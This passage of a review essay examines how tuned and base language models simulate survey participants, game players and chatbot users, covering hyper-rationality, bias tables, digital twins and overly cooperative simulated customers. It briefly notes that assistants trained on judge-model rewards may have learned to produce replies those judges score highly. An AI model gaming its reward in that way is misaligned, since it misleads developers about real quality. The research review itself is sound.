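| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's own choices correlated at 0.48 with the expected-value rule. When the models reasoned before answering, all of them followed the rule more closely than people did, and GPT-4o hardly departed from it. When they answered directly, they followed it less closely than people did, but their answers were not especially human either. Liu and colleagues fitted psychological models to GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers, and the best fit implied that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes ignored the probabilities.

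Reasoning raised every model's correlation with people's choices, but for three of the four models it also increased the average squared error, from 0.114 to 0.163 for Llama 3 70B. The error probably rose because the reasoned answers did not vary. On 1,000 randomly chosen problems, Liu and colleagues got the same answer every time, even with a sampling temperature of 0.7. Such a model can pick the more popular gamble more often than before and still reproduce none of the disagreement among people.

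Adding demographic profiles to the prompt did not change the overall result, but asking GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys made its predictions less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

A model told to simulate an emotional participant can instead calculate the best choice and then follow the instruction. In a sample reply from *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a model instructed to show fear works out that the gamble has the better expected value, then declines it because "the user wants me to show fear". The paper calls this thinking about emotion, as opposed to emotional thinking. Steering the model's internal representations towards an emotion made it more averse to risk, but it still took account of the expected payoff, as psychological theory predicts for people. However, the effects of steering were smaller and less reliable.

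### What people expect of one another

Liu and colleagues also tested how models interpret other people's choices. Choosing one candy over two others suggests a stronger liking for it than taking it when nothing else is on offer. In an earlier experiment by Jern and colleagues, people ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular candy. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those from a mathematical model based on the assumption that people choose rationally.

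When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, its rankings correlated at 0.97 with people's, and at 0.87 in a harder version that used electric shocks instead of candies. The models therefore resemble people's beliefs about others more than they resemble people's behavior. This matters when a researcher checks a simulation by reading it, because a reviewer who expects people to behave sensibly will find an overly sensible participant convincing.

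Liu and colleagues suggest two causes. Authors and editors remove mistakes from text before they publish it, which would affect both base and tuned models. Raters in preference training may also reward the behaviour they expect of people, which would affect only tuned models. The study did not compare tuned models with base models, so it cannot separate the two causes.

### Biases that appear after tuning

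Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) seem to have found the opposite in *Instructed to Bias*. They tested base and tuned models for three well-known departures from rational choice, and tuning usually made the departures larger.

The first was the *certainty effect*. Most people prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000, worth $800 on average, to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, worth $750. Multiplying both probabilities by four gives an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000. The chance of $4,000 is still worth more on average, but most people now choose the certain $3,000. Someone who weighed the value of each sum by its probability would not switch, however much they valued the two sums.

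*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible. "All diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent; therefore some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, but it is easy to accept because the conclusion is true. The *decoy effect* occurs when shoppers change their preference between two products because of a third that is plainly worse than one of them.

For each bias, the researchers compared a neutral version of a question with one designed to trigger the bias. A score of 0 means the trigger made no difference, and 1 means the largest possible shift in the direction people shift. Each cell shows the score before and after tuning.

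| Bias | GPT-3 davinci → text-davinci-003 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral 7B → Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy favouring the cheaper product | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
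| Decoy favouring the dearer product | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

The Mistral and T5 comparisons are the most informative about instruction tuning, because OpenAI did not publish everything that changed between its models.

A base model can score zero without reasoning carefully, because a model that ignores the content of a question cannot be swayed by it. In the decoy questions, davinci chose the last option nearly every time, whatever the products were. When Itzhak and colleagues showed the Mistral base model examples of unrelated choices before the test questions, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of its tuned version. The other base models' scores stayed low. Among the GPT-3 models, those that judged arguments more accurately also showed more belief bias, perhaps because a model has to follow an argument before a plausible conclusion can mislead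 it.

### How both results can hold

Itzhak and colleagues compared tuned models with base models, while Liu and colleagues compared tuned models with people. A tuned model can be more biased than its base version and still be more rational than a person.

The prompts also differed. The models in *Instructed to Bias* gave a choice immediately, whereas those in Liu and colleagues' study became highly rational only after reasoning in writing. A tuned model may therefore show human biases when it answers immediately and lose many of them when it reasons in writing first. Turning reasoning on or off can change how a simulated participant behaves, and neither setting is sure to match the people in the study.

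How rational a model's answers are also depends on the type of question. In experiments by Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that the models it analysed judged the probabilities of gains more rationally than people, while GPT-4 Turbo judged the probabilities of losses less rationally.

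A model can also follow expected value closely while misjudging the probabilities. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tested people and five models on a betting task. DeepSeek and one of two OpenAI models chose almost deterministically according to estimated expected value, while people varied. Yet all five models distorted the probabilities more than people did.

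Even a close match in overall choices may be misleading. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models learned about options by trying them repeatedly. Their overall choices looked human, but they arrived at them by reacting more strongly to the most recent outcomes than people did. A simulation like this could reproduce one published experiment but fail if a researcher changed the order of wins and losses.

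### Whether the biases come from tuning

Later work by some of the same researchers, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), traced the biases to pretraining. They trained two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and scored the resulting models on 32 biases.

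Models with the same base had more similar bias scores than models with the same instruction data, which is evidence against the instruction data having created the biases. On a measure of how cleanly groups separate, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. The separation was weak in absolute terms, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

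Tuning did not always add bias. In the original OLMo, it lowered the certainty score from 0.00 to −0.13 and the belief score for valid arguments from 0.04 to −0.32, away from the human pattern. But it raised the score for invalid arguments from 0.00 to 0.53.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from base training. But every model in the exchange had undergone instruction tuning, so their experiment shows only that the choice of base model matters more than the choice of instruction data. Tuning itself could still have a substantial effect, since on the three biases for which they give separate figures, the base models scored close to zero before tuning. Most likely, base training supplies the patterns and tuning makes them visible in the answers. The exchange also covered only instruction data, so preference training and reinforcement learning could have different effects.

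### Consistency between people and within one person

Real people hold opinions that don't fit well together, and they act against their opinions. Simulated people seem to do this less, as Suchecki and Florès found in GPT-5-mini's survey answers. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers nearly universal. Both findings suggest that a model relies too heavily on the description of a person, so that a simulated churchgoer answers every question as a churchgoer, even those a real one would answer as a tenant or a football fan.

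However, simulated people who agree with each other may still be individually incoherent. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025) used an experiment in which 929 US adults played an attacker facing two defended targets. Each participant estimated the probability that new security measures protected the first target, the second or both, and then chose which target to attack, if any. GPT-4.1 did the same task using each participant's demographic details.

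People gave 340 different combinations of probabilities, and the model gave 19. The model then almost always attacked the target it had just rated most likely to be protected, which people did only 24.7 per cent of the time. The simulated attackers were nearly identical to one another, and each was more self-contradictory than a typical person. Researchers studying how beliefs lead to actions would therefore have to check that link directly, since it may be reversed even in a very uniform sample.

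### Digital twins

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more information about each person would solve these problems. It used *digital twins*, which are models given extensive data about particular individuals. Each twin's prompt contained one person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and other subjects. The researchers ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, in which 1,784 people and their twins answered the same questions.

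They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale's width. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who give higher answers have twins who do too.

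| Source of the answer | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with the full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only modestly above the 0.629 that random answers score. Using the full set of answers did not significantly improve accuracy over using the demographic facts. It did raise the correlation, but only to about 0.2, which the researchers compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins' average answer to a question was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. The average of a random sample of eight to ten people would be off by about as much.

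Peng and colleagues name "hyper-rationality" as one of five distortions. According to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, the study's digital twins reasoned better than their human counterparts on questions with logical traps or objective answers, and behaved irrationally only where they could draw on classic studies in their training data. If so, a twin that reproduces a famous bias may be drawing on published results, and the bias could disappear in a new experiment on the same theme.

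The twins also gave some answers that were more flattering, or *socially desirable*, than people's. InternetUA reports that they were more likely to say that other people can be trusted, and that they claimed less use of TikTok and Netflix. Real respondents shade their answers in the same direction, so the human baseline may already have been too favourable. The twins were also more accepting of targeted advertising and of hiring by algorithm, which looks more like optimism about technology than social desirability. Since every twin ran on GPT-4.1, a tuned model, the study does not show which of these distortions a base model would share.

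### Approved conduct and actual conduct

Shapira and colleagues argue that preference training shifts a model from a *descriptive* account of how people act towards a *normative* account of how they ought to act. Annotators reward conduct they approve of, so a tuned model should predict people well when they follow norms and badly when they do not.

To test this, they compared 120 base models with tuned versions from the same developers. The models predicted 10,050 decisions by real people in four families of games. Each consisted of several rounds:

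- **Bargaining:** two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which loses value with each round of delay.
- **Persuasion:** over 20 rounds, a seller who knows whether a product is good sends messages to a buyer, who decides whether to buy. The seller profits from every sale, so the buyer has to judge the seller's honesty from past rounds.
- **Negotiation:** a buyer and a seller exchange price offers for one item. Either can accept, refuse, or walk away and deal with someone else.
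- **Repeated matrix games:** two players choose between two actions at once, ten times in a row. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The other was the Battle of the Sexes, in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

Each model received the rules, the person's role and everything that had happened so far, then gave a probability for the person's next decision instead of playing the game itself.

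### One bargaining game

In an invented example of such a prediction, Alice and Bob have three rounds to divide $100. Each round of delay reduces the money's value by 10 per cent, and if they fail to agree, they get nothing. Alice first offers Bob $40. He refuses and proposes an even split. Alice refuses that and offers him $35 in the final round.

After two rounds of delay, $35 is worth about $28 in first-round money. A player who cares only about money should accept, because the alternative is nothing, and an adviser would probably recommend the same. But Bob has refused $40 and made a fair proposal, and Alice has answered with a worse offer. Refusing again would lose him $28 and Alice about $53, and some people will accept that loss to punish her.

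In the first round, the same $35 would only have been a low opening offer. To predict Bob's decision in the third round, a model has to use the sequence of offers and allow for the possibility that Bob will retaliate, even if the model would not recommend it.

Like Aher and colleagues, Shapira and colleagues read the model's token probabilities for the valid answers ("accept" and "reject") and rescale them to add up to 1. They record Bob's actual decision as 1 if he accepts and 0 if he rejects. In each pair of models, the winner is the one whose probabilities correlate more strongly with these values across all decisions in a family of games.

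### Repeated games and single decisions

The table shows how many comparisons each side won. The last two rows come from separate datasets in which each person's decision stood alone.

| Setting | Human decisions or problems | Base model won | Tuned model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 decisions | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 decisions | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 decisions | 25 | 1 |
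| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 decisions | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 2,416 games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 1,001 problems | 28 | 62 |

In the repeated games, base models did better than their tuned versions in 213 comparisons and worse in 22. Some differences were large. In bargaining, the correlation with people's decisions was 0.39 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and −0.27 for the tuned version, which tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people refused. The advantage of base models also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

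The prompt format does not explain base models' advantage. The main comparison gave base models plain text and tuned models a chat, but base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format. Changing the instructions also made little difference. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 comparisons to 3 with a prompt to predict what a participant had decided, and 100 to 6 with one that described the participant as selfish. Tuned models' poor predictions therefore do not simply come from treating a request for a prediction as a request for advice.

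Tuned models predicted people's decisions better in the first round, when there was no history. They won 61 comparisons to 32 in bargaining, 30 to 23 in persuasion and 39 to 33 in negotiation, although the last margin is small enough to be chance. From the second round onwards, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 31 to 8 in persuasion and 56 to 1 in negotiation. The first-round results come from the same games and players as the later ones, which makes them a closer comparison than the one-shot matrix games and lotteries, for which the researchers predicted the share of people choosing each option instead of individual decisions.

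The lottery result doesn't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that tuned models are too rational about gambles. Shapira and colleagues show only that tuned models predicted people better than base models did, and both could still predict poorly. They also measured the models' probabilities without letting them reason first, and reasoning is what made Liu and colleagues' models too rational.

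### Why lost ability does not explain it

Shapira and colleagues argue that tuned models keep the base model's knowledge, but that tuning changes which behaviour they predict. Post-training can also damage a base model's abilities, but if that were the whole explanation, tuned models should have done worse everywhere, including in one-shot games and lotteries. The mechanism follows from the formula for preference training, which raises the probability of responses that annotators approve of and lowers the probability of bluffing, grudges and revenge.

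The argument uses "normative" for both what annotators approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, and what game theory prescribes, and the two sometimes conflict. Game theory prescribes a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, that means betrayal. Across the one-shot games, tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models and 0.62 for people's choices. Tuned models also beat base models 57 to 14 on games of the Prisoner's Dilemma type. Annotators' approval of cooperation is a poor explanation for that success. Shapira and colleagues suggest instead that tuning may reinforce the textbook answer, since textbooks discuss one-shot games at length.

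In the repeated games, the evidence for a bias towards approved conduct is indirect. A low correlation shows that a model's probabilities don't match people's decisions, but not that it predicted too much fairness. Tuned models might instead be worse at using a long history, whatever conduct it contains. *Rationality Check!* (2025) offers some separate support for the bias, since it found that models were more inclined to cooperate than people and more similar to one another. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing whether tuned models predict generous responses to a history better than vengeful ones.

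### How far the results reach

The human players in all four families of games played against language models. In bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, the interface gave the opponent a human name and did not reveal that it was a model. In the matrix games, players knew they might be facing an artificial agent. The players' reactions were genuine, but they were reacting to a model's offers, and games between two people might have gone differently.

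Shapira and colleagues also excluded many comparisons. They dropped a pair from a family of games if either model put less than 80 per cent of its probability on valid decisions, on average, or if neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. Without these filters, base models still won a clear majority of comparisons, 380 to 100, but the ratio fell from 9.7:1 to 3.8:1. The pairs are also not fully independent, because 32 of the 120 come from the Qwen family and some pairs share a model.

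A model could win a comparison and still predict poorly, since no model, base or tuned, reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation. The comparison requires a base version that researchers can download, so every model was open-weight, and none had more than 72 billion parameters. The strongest commercial assistants remain untested, and their size or later training might change the results.

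Shapira and colleagues may also have favoured the base models by using only token probabilities. Hu and colleagues found that tuned models' stated percentages predict people's answers better than their token probabilities do. Asking the tuned models what percentage of people would refuse Alice's last offer could narrow the gap.

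## Simulated users who are too cooperative

Developers sometimes test or train an AI assistant by having a tuned model play the user. These simulated users tend to be clear, patient and easy to please, whereas a real person can refuse an offer, lose patience or walk away, as the players in Shapira and colleagues' bargaining games did.

### Why developers simulate users

Developers need to test an assistant over several turns, because people reveal what they want gradually and react to what they get. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out a problem with replaying old conversations, which is that a recorded reply such as "that one" can stop making sense when a new version of the assistant asks a different question. People can play the user instead, but they cost more than a simulator. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues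 (2025) spent $5 to $7 on each human conversation and about ten cents on each simulated one.

In τ-bench, a widely used test, a model plays an airline passenger or a shopper with a set task, such as changing a booking. The assistant being tested has to look up records, follow company policy and make the right changes to a database. When simulated conversations are used for training, a judge model scores each one, and its scores serve as rewards for reinforcement learning.

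### An obliging customer and a realistic one

Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle after the shop's 30-day limit. A tuned model playing her might open with "Hello! I'd like to return the kettle from order 40417, delivered on 2 March, because the lid leaks. Could you please help?" When the assistant explains the limit, she replies, "I understand, thank you for checking. Would store credit be possible?" She accepts a small voucher and thanks the assistant again.

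A real customer might begin with "kettle leaks want my money back". When the assistant asks for the order number, he writes "no idea, got it last month". When it tells him about the limit, he adds "it was broken when it came", which may mean that a different policy applies. He closes the window when it offers him a voucher. To serve him well, the assistant has to find the order, notice the new fact and avoid mistaking his silence for satisfaction, but the obliging simulated customer tests none of these skills.

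Both exchanges are invented, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured similar differences. The researchers had 451 people carry out the 165 tasks in τ-bench and compared them with 31 simulators talking to the same assistant. The table shows the percentage of messages with each feature. They identified the features mainly by matching words and patterns.

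| Feature of the user's message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Switches to another approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

The assistant completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. The people were also playing assigned roles, so real customers might have been even harder to help.

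*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users' conversations with about 1,000 real chatbot conversations. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini wrote 418 when told to play "a human user", and GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when given a persona suited to the task. Simulated users also gave more positive feedback and disclosed more about themselves. Adding the personas made the disclosure less realistic for all three prompted models. For GPT-5.2, the total variation distance from real users rose from 0.58 to 0.92. A model told that it is a newly diagnosed diabetic will probably mention the diagnosis, whereas a real patient may just ask what to eat.

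The gap is harder to see in some settings. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding assistants, human judges who saw a real and a simulated user side by side mistook the simulated user for the real one 46 per cent of the time, close to chance.

### Customers who do not leave

Someone assigned to book a flight has no reason to decide against flying. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied users who were free to leave, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave Claude the beginning of a real conversation, asked it to write the customer's next message, and had a second model classify both the real and the simulated message.

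Among customers who never paid, 25.1 per cent of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of simulated ones. The share that seemed to be considering a purchase was 21.9 per cent for real messages and 40.1 per cent for simulated ones. For example, a simulated customer asked "How much?" where the real one had written "Busy". The difference was especially large after a sales pitch, when 45 per cent of real customers and 75 per cent of simulated ones seemed to be considering a purchase. A company that tested its sales agent on these simulated customers would overestimate how well pitching works.

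Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient reduced the average excess in engagement from 0.24 to −0.04 on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Simulated non-buyers were still slightly too keen, and simulated buyers became too reluctant, so Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error. This conclusion is too strong, because the simulator did not know who would eventually pay. If two customers with the same history later act differently, even a perfect simulator will seem too keen compared with the one who leaves and too reluctant compared with the one who buys.

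### Disagreeing for the wrong reasons

Some recent models argue more than real users do. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had Luna, a GPT-6 model from OpenAI, write the user's next message in 1,777 real conversations. In each conversation, the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. The table shows how often the user disputed the assistant's reply. A language model judged whether the assistant's position was correct.

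| Assistant's reply | Real users | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenges the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorses the user's view, correctly | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses the user's view, incorrectly | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users responded mainly to whether the assistant agreed with them, while Luna, playing those users, responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna explained why it was wrong. This resembles the excess knowledge of simulated survey participants and pupils.

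The pattern varies between models. Like people, Claude Opus 5.5 disputed challenges more often than endorsements, but it disputed both at least twice as often as people did. A simulated user like Luna is a poor test of whether an assistant gives in to social pressure, because it pushes back mostly when the assistant is wrong and should change its answer.

### Training a model on the user's side

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM-8b, to be a user from the start. They trained it on 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection. It learned to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's replies, and to add a special marker where the user stopped.

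A simulator also needs a task, so Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize each user's general aim. They left the details out of the summaries because a model given every detail would just repeat what it was given. UserLM-8b learned to write the first message from the summary, and later messages from the summary and the conversation so far.

*Perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, measures how well a model predicts what real users wrote, and lower is better. On conversations from a different collection, UserLM-8b, which was trained from the base version of Llama 3 8B, scored 7.4. The same training applied to the tuned version gave 27.3, which suggests that assistant training leaves behavior that is hard to remove. The base model also needed this training. Without it, the base Llama scored 40.9 and the tuned one 36.3 when given the same summaries.

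Two further tests checked whether the simulator kept behaving like a user. In the *role adherence* test, the user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. The simulator fails if it gives one. In the *intent adherence* test, the assistant cannot answer and suggests a different topic. The simulator passes if it sticks to its original question. A third test compared where simulated and real users ended conversations. It used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false endings and has a maximum of 100.

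| Test | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B, tuned | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role adherence | 39% | 63% | 94% |
| Intent adherence | 71% | 78% | 95% |
| Ending the conversation (F1) | 1 | 4 | 64 |

GPT-4o tried to answer its own question in most of the role tests, apparently because its assistant character persisted while it played the user. The intent results are harder to interpret because some real users would accept a change of topic and the test has no human baseline.

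GPT-4o succeeded on 65 mathematics and programming tasks 74.6 per cent of the time when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user, and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b repeated itself more, varied its pace and often added requirements, such as a name for the function. It also conveyed about 76 per cent of the information in the task, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-4o.

### Harder is not always more realistic

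The drop to 57.4 per cent shows that UserLM-8b is a more difficult user. But no people attempted the same tasks, so it is unclear which figure is closer to the result with real users. A simulator can make an assistant fail by leaving out information that a real user would have given.

In τ-bench, where each user has detailed instructions to follow, assistants did worse with UserLM-8b than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty with complex role-play. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. On their 100-point index of resemblance to real users, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

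In Liu and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, UserLM-8b was the closest to real users on most measures. Many of the conversations in that comparison were ordinary chats from WildChat, like the model's training data. It probably simulates casual chatbot users well but customers with complicated requests poorly.

### Assistants trained on simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) judged simulators by the assistants trained with them. They trained copies of one small tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. The four main simulators all came from the same 14-billion-parameter tuned Qwen model. Three were role-playing versions, and the fourth was fine-tuned on the users' messages in WildChat.

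In the final test, 283 people worked on a writing task, such as a blog post, for at least five turns. At each turn they chose the better of two assistants' replies. The assistant trained with the plain role-playing user won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the original assistant, so the training had made no detectable difference. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1 per cent against the original and 57.3 per cent against the one trained with the role-playing user. Both 95 per cent confidence intervals were entirely above 50 per cent.

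The human study did not include the more elaborate role-playing simulators. Suh and colleagues tested those on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. Judge models check each reply against a list of requirements.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate against original assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
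| Role-play after a real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Giving simulated users personas, such as an impatient user, helped, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user simulator still beat the one trained with personas 58.5 per cent of the time. Using a larger, newer model to play the personas brought no significant gain, whereas enlarging the fine-tuned simulator to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate of the assistant trained with it to 75.0 per cent. The benefit was greatest in open-ended work such as creative writing and absent in mathematics and coding.

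WildBench draws on the same source as the fine-tuned simulator's training data, which may favour that simulator, but the people in the writing study were new users. The fine-tuned simulator started from a tuned model, so its advantage came from learning from real users. A base model might have been a better starting point. It is unknown whether much larger assistants would benefit as much.

### Whether a crude simulator can rank assistants

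A developer may only want to know which of two assistants is better. If an overly cooperative simulator raises every assistant's score equally, the ranking will still be right. Dou and colleagues offer some support for this. Ratings from conversations with a simple role-playing user correlated with human ratings at 0.61 for mathematics tutoring and 0.55 for writing documents. Adding a profile of each user raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. However, the researchers extracted the profiles from the same conversations they were simulating, so a developer testing a new product would not have them.

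Results for search and recommendation are also mixed. *AutoSim* (2026), by Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, tested a simulator that ranked 12 search systems much as human assessors did, with a rank correlation of 0.66 on one year's data and 0.91 on two others. In the first year, the correlation fell to 0.33 among the six most closely matched systems. The agreement came from the simulator's skill at judging search results, and it remained when the persona was removed. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that a simulated user ranked versions of one recommender acceptably but struggled with more varied systems.

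A simulated user can distort rankings by making some assistants look better than others. For example, asking good questions helps an assistant little if the user volunteers everything. Suh and colleagues' results include a clear case. When the test user was a plain role-playing simulator, judge models gave the original assistant 68.5 out of 100, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator 88.5, and the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator 88.7. People saw no difference between the first two and preferred the third. When the fine-tuned simulator was the test user, the scores were 60.9, 72.9 and 82.5. These scores reflected the third assistant's advantage but still overrated the second. The judge models had also supplied the training rewards, so the assistants may have learned to produce responses that those models score highly.

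Results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only this model moved an assistant's success rate on τ-bench's shopping tasks from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. The ranking of two assistants could therefore reverse if they were tested with different simulators. Using a single simulated user also hides how an assistant's success varies between people. The assistant succeeded on 50.6 per cent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

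Even a correct ranking does not show whether the best system is good enough to release. On one set of search requests, real users' queries found nothing relevant 86 per cent of the time. In those cases, Zerhoudi and colleagues' prompted simulator wrote a query that found something relevant 57 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for a version fine-tuned on real users. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare assistants broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking and the main conclusions hold.

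## The assistant's character in role-played individuals

When Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user, it often tried to answer its own question, apparently because it had returned to the assistant's role. Other traces of the assistant are harder to spot. A simulated nurse from Ohio, asked about bus lanes, may stay in role throughout but still answer at length, say that she understands why drivers are frustrated, set out the case for each side and add that everyone deserves to be heard. Some real nurses talk like this, but if a delivery driver and a student simulated by the same model do too, the common source is probably the *assistant persona*, the helpful, polite and careful character that post-training makes a model's default.

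### How the default character gets into a persona

This starts with the chat format. In terms of Kang's mixture of voices, a base model spreads its predictions over everyone who might have written the text so far. Post-training concentrates those predictions on one author, the assistant, whenever the context ends with the marker for the assistant's turn.

A persona prompt adds evidence for a different author but leaves the marker in place, so a model prompted to be a nurse still simulates an assistant playing a nurse. This portrayal can be accurate about whatever the prompt specifies.

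However, a prompt of one or two sentences doesn't specify how long the nurse's answers are, how sure she sounds, whether she moralises or what she thinks of bus lanes. A base model would fill these gaps with the habits and opinions of many different nurses, but a tuned model may fill them with the assistant's. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI developer Anthropic, uses the term *persona leakage* for assistant traits that appear in text not written in the assistant's voice.

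As a conversation gets longer, the model's own replies accumulate and the persona prompt becomes a small part of the context. If those replies sound like the assistant, each one is further evidence that the assistant is speaking.

### Real and role-played speech

Kang compared seven base models with their tuned versions as simulated speakers in five collections of conversations. In one collection, a user with a private list of preferences plans a day out with an assistant. One conversation opens with the assistant asking how the user is. The real user said they were fine and thanked the assistant, and the base model replied similarly. The tuned model said it was in town for the day, asked for recommendations and requested outdoor seating.

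Tuned models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, depending on the model, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Part of this gap comes from the counting method. The model used to count preferences detected the list's exact wording more readily than a paraphrase, and tuned models repeated that wording.

Kang also measured how well the models predicted what real users wrote next. On Reddit conversations, perplexity was 10.7 for the base version of Mistral Small 24B and 13.5 for the tuned version. For Qwen3 14B, whose tuned version is a reasoning model, perplexity rose from 13.3 to 86. The effect therefore varies greatly between models. The prompts may also contribute to the gap between base and tuned versions, because only the tuned models were told to act as the user.

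In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Each prompt described the user whose reply the model had to imitate. A classifier trained to tell real replies from generated ones was right at least 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Improving the prompts and selecting among several candidate replies lowered its accuracy only to between 70 and 80 per cent.

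Base models were the hardest to detect. Toxicity was among the most useful clues for nearly every model, and words expressing affection, optimism and other positive emotions also helped distinguish model text from human text. Assistant training would likely change these features. The base models sounded more like social media users, but two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus, were among the models whose choice of topics differed most from people's.

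### A direction for the assistant inside the model

As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character in the activations of three tuned models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, including a consultant, a gamer and a ghost. Every character answered the same 240 questions under five prompts, which gave 1,200 replies per character.

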